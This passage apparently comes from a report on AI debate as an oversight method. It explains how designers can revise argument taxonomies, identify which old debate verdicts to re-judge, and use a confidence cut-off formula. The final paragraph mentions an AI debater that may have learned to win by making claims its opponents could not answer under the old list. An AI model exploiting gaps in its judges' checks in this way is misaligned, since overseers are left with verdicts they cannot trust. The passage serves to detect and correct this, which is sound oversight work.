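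Designers could test a taxonomy's categories by adapting an experiment by Chalaguine and colleagues, who took the counterargument to one reason for not exercising and offered it as a reply to other reasons in the same group. On average, about 80% of the swapped replies seemed suitable to at least half the people who judged them. If replies work equally well across two categories, designers can probably merge the categories. If replies work for only some of the arguments in a category, designers should consider splitting it. A reply that fails everywhere is probably just a bad reply. For example, one student who was too busy to exercise suggested joining a team with a friend, and few people thought this answered anyone else's lack of time.

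When designers merge two entries, they should keep both wordings as examples so that software can recognise either one later. They should also never reuse an old label for something else, so that old transcripts keep their meaning. CATO's factors run from F1 to F27 with no F9, and designers of a debate taxonomy could leave similar gaps when they drop entries.

### Which earlier verdicts need judging again?

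The answer depends on what the list did in the old debates.

| Change | If the list only labelled arguments | If the list limited what debaters could say |
|---|---|---|
| New category | Relabel arguments marked "other" or placed in similar categories | Judge again where the new argument could change the verdict |
| Split | Relabel arguments in the old category | Judge again if the broad category hid an important argument from the debaters |
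| Merge | Replace both labels with one | Judge again if the judge counted the same argument twice |

Designers can use the earlier test of stability to identify the verdicts in question. They add the new argument to the set of possible arguments and check whether it could change the result. They should also add its known replies. For example, an old debate might already contain the point about a minimum price. That point would seem to defeat the pressure argument unless designers also added Bob's answer about desperation.

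With many old debates, designers can start with the close ones. If an argument divides the odds in favour of legal sales by *r*, it can reverse a verdict in favour only when the judge's confidence was below

*r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

For *r* = 3, that means verdicts with less than 75% confidence. Because *r* will vary between debates, a higher value would be safer, such as 9, which raises the cut-off to 90%. Designers should also judge a random sample of the remaining debates again, since one fact can overturn even a confident verdict. An AI judge can be inconsistent, as CHAL's adjudicator was, so they should repeat each test several times.

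Courts usually avoid this work by leaving old decisions settled. A legal scholar quoted by Gray and colleagues observes that when new relevant factors emerge, courts often add them to the list they consult in later decisions. This approach may be good enough for a debate whose result nobody has relied on, but it is less suitable when the verdict approved an AI system's plan that is still in use.

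Developers need to do more than correct the record if they have already used the verdicts for training. A debater that won by making claims its opponents couldn't answer with the old list may have learned to keep making them. The developers would have to retrain it with the corrected verdicts, or at least test whether it still makes those claims now that its opponents can answer them.
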